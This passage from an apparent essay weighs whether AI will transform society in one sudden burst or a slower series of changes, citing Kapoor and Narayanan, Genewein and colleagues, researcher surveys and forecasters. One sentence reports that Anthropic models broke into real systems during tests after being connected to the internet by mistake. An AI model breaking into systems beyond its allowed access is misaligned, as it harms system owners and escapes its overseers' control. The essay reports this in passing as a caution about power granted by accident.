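At either rate, a capability takes several years to go from its first use to its widest use, even if the best models stop improving. Genewein and colleagues list tasks that might become cheap in this way, including proofs like the one for Navier–Stokes, searches for new uses of existing drugs, and translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

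The slower rate is the safer estimate for the next ten years. Part of the 13-fold fall in prices comes from competition between companies, which can't sell below cost forever, and the measurements go back only to 2023. More advanced models may also need much more computing power. In contests such as cyberattack and defence, an older model may be of little use once the other side has a newer one. For most other work, such as proving a theorem or writing a program, a result that works is just as useful when it comes from an older model.

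As AI gets cheaper, adoption may rise gradually if millions of users can afford slightly different amounts. Separate changes are more likely when a price crosses a threshold that matters to many users at once, for example when an AI search becomes cheaper than a day of an expert's time.

### Why AGI might not be a turning point

Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that the arrival of AGI would bring no sudden change. They contrast it with the first atomic bomb, which unmistakably worked and within weeks had helped to end a war. People would argue about whether AGI had arrived, and companies would still need products, trained staff and new procedures before it affected the economy.

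The argument about definitions is that people disagree about what AGI means and would also struggle to tell when AI had reached it. Some definitions refer to effects, such as outperforming people at most economically valuable work. Whether AI does that depends partly on what people allow it to do, so nobody can test for it in a laboratory. Other definitions refer to human-like understanding, which researchers can't observe directly. Most of the rest rely on benchmarks, which a model can pass without being useful. If AGI is defined by its large effects, people can recognise it only after those effects have occurred.

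Kapoor and Narayanan also distinguish capability, which is what a model can do, from power, which is what people let it do, such as ordering materials or running experiments without approval. A more capable model gains power only if companies and governments grant it, and they could do so gradually. This distinction calls for caution, because people can also grant power by accident. In incidents in summer 2026, Anthropic's models broke into real systems during tests because someone had connected them to the internet by mistake.

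They make an exception for AI that could improve itself without limit, which they accept might have some sudden effects, even if most uses spread slowly. They want early warnings of such self-improvement, but point out that AGI could arrive long before or long after it.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) set out their current position on a chart that plots how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society against how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. In their view, many AI executives see the potential but ignore the obstacles, while defenders of existing professions and rules do the reverse. They want more people to take both seriously.

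In medicine, for example, an optimist expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and a sceptic answers that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are an obstacle, but they look for ways to reduce it, asking whether simulations or different approval rules could make drug testing faster. If people could speed up testing, the changes in medicine would come sooner.

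They also have some evidence against an imminent burst. They asked AI agents to do open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected them. The test may soon be out of date, and they plan to repeat it with better models. But it supports their view that AI is improving faster at work that a program can check than at everything else.

### Could a series become so fast that it looks like one event?

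Under hyperbolic growth, discoveries that depend on AI's ability would come closer and closer together, but the delay before people can use each one would not necessarily shrink in the same way.

Suppose five changes each require one more doubling of AI ability than the one before. The first is a software product that takes a month to release, and the last is a medical treatment that takes six years to test. The table shows the month in which each change takes effect if AI ability doubles every 12 months, and if each doubling takes about 30 percent less time than the last.

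| Delay before use | Steady doubling | Faster and faster doubling | Faster and faster doubling, delays ten times shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| 1 year | 36 | 32 | 22 |
| 2 years | 60 | 50 | 29 |
| 4 years | 96 | 79 | 36 |
| 6 years | 132 | 106 | 41 |

With steady doubling, the five changes are spread over almost ten years. Hyperbolic growth shortens that to just under eight, so people would still experience a series. If AI also cut every delay to a tenth of its length, all five would take effect within two and a half years, less than one American presidential term. Voters, lawmakers and schools would have little time to respond to one change before the next, and it would hardly matter to them whether the changes came in a fast series or all at once.

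The example assumes that the hardest discoveries also take the longest to put to use. If the easiest ones took the longest instead, the changes could bunch together under steady growth, because the early discoveries would still be in testing when the later ones were ready. With hyperbolic growth, any discoveries beyond the fifth would also arrive within about seven months, before the formula reached infinity. After that, only the delays between discovery and use would keep the changes apart.

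Delays that depend on AI's own work, such as writing software or designing a factory, could shrink a great deal, but others depend on biology, construction or public consent. AI research could therefore advance in a burst, as AI 2027 describes, while society goes through a series of changes, as Genewein and colleagues describe.

### Would a slow series be anything new?

The past century also brought a series of transformative changes, including antibiotics, jet travel, computers and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* classes both electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. If AI's changes take as long to spread as those did, it isn't obvious why they need a new name.

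The answer depends on why adoption is slow. If each technology takes a long time to spread but many can spread at once, slow adoption delays the changes without making them less frequent. Suppose that one major technology used to appear every ten years and each took thirty years to spread, so three were spreading at any time. AI then starts producing one a year, and each still takes thirty years to spread. For the first thirty years, society keeps completing one major change a decade. After that, it completes one every year.

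But if the same managers, regulators and builders have to deal with every new technology and can handle only three at once, society still completes one major change every ten years, and the rest wait in a queue. That would be ordinary technical change with more inventions to choose from. There are already signs of such a queue in science, where more researchers report a growing backlog of untested ideas than a shrinking one.

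In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, an interview with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, one speaker describes the Industrial Revolution as many innovations in farming, transport, law, finance and cities that came at about the same time and supported one another. More horsepower was only one of them. By this comparison, smarter AI would be one part of a larger transition, and a missing innovation elsewhere could delay several changes at once.

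Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, say it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and AI 2027. A series of changes looks like a middle ground, since it combines fast progress in AI with obstacles elsewhere. Their 2026 essay comes close to this position. They still disagree with Genewein and colleagues, mostly about how many obstacles AI could remove and how soon.

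### What researchers and forecasters expect

In a 2022 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, most respondents thought human-level AI would probably lead to dramatically faster technological progress within thirty years, but probably not within two. The survey defined human-level AI as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave this speedup a 20 percent chance within two years of human-level AI and an 80 percent chance within thirty. For machines vastly better than people at all professions, the medians were 10 percent within two years and 60 percent within thirty.

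Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). A small majority thought there was at least an even chance that one argument was broadly correct, namely that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. Both surveys predate the first reasoning models, so they are a poor guide to what researchers think now. The wording of the question also matters, since respondents seem more open to such an acceleration when someone first explains the mechanism.

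In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how much AI would matter by 2040. The median answer was about as much as electricity or the car, and the experts saw roughly a one-in-three chance that it would matter as much as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution. These answers concern the size of the change more than its speed, but electricity is also the favourite example of people who expect slow adoption.

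Individual forecasters have given much higher chances of a burst since METR's report, though people who follow AI closely enough to publish forecasts are not a random sample. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert at about 20 percent, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. Both thought the difference was not huge. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so someone can take a burst seriously and still expect a much slower path. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow a government within a year, if nobody slows down.

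Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that the discussion about safety should focus on the explosion. That doubt seems reasonable for planning too, because a government may have to prepare for dangerous abilities whether they arrive in one month or over five years.

### Observations that would tell the pictures apart

If AI research is going to speed up progress in every other field, AI's gains on work that programs can check should soon be followed by gains on work that they can't. The repeated trials by Kapoor and colleagues are one test of this. If reviewers start accepting the agents' papers within a year, and AI also becomes good at jobs such as video editing without special training for each, Patel's burst becomes much more likely. If AI keeps setting records in mathematics while reviewers keep rejecting its papers, the changes are more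 likely to come in a series, led by the fields where work is easy to check.

Delays outside AI research matter just as much. Researchers could record how long a discovery takes to reach its first ordinary use in medicine, materials and construction. Shorter delays in all three would point towards a burst of changes. If delays fell sharply in materials but hardly at all in medicine, the changes would be spread out.

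If the best models stopped improving for a year or two while new groups of users kept adopting older abilities as prices fell, that would be direct evidence that falling prices can produce successive changes. If adoption also stopped growing, price was probably not the main obstacle.

Kapoor and Narayanan predict that a company's announcement of AGI will have no consequences for businesses or policymakers. This is the simplest prediction to check. Economists could compare AI use, hiring and output in the two years before such an announcement with the two years after it. A clear break in these trends would count against the prediction, unless the announcement came with a much better model, since the model alone could explain the break. Steady trends would fit both a gradual change and the early part of a series, so to distinguish the two, economists would also have to count the major technologies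 that reach wide use in the following decade.
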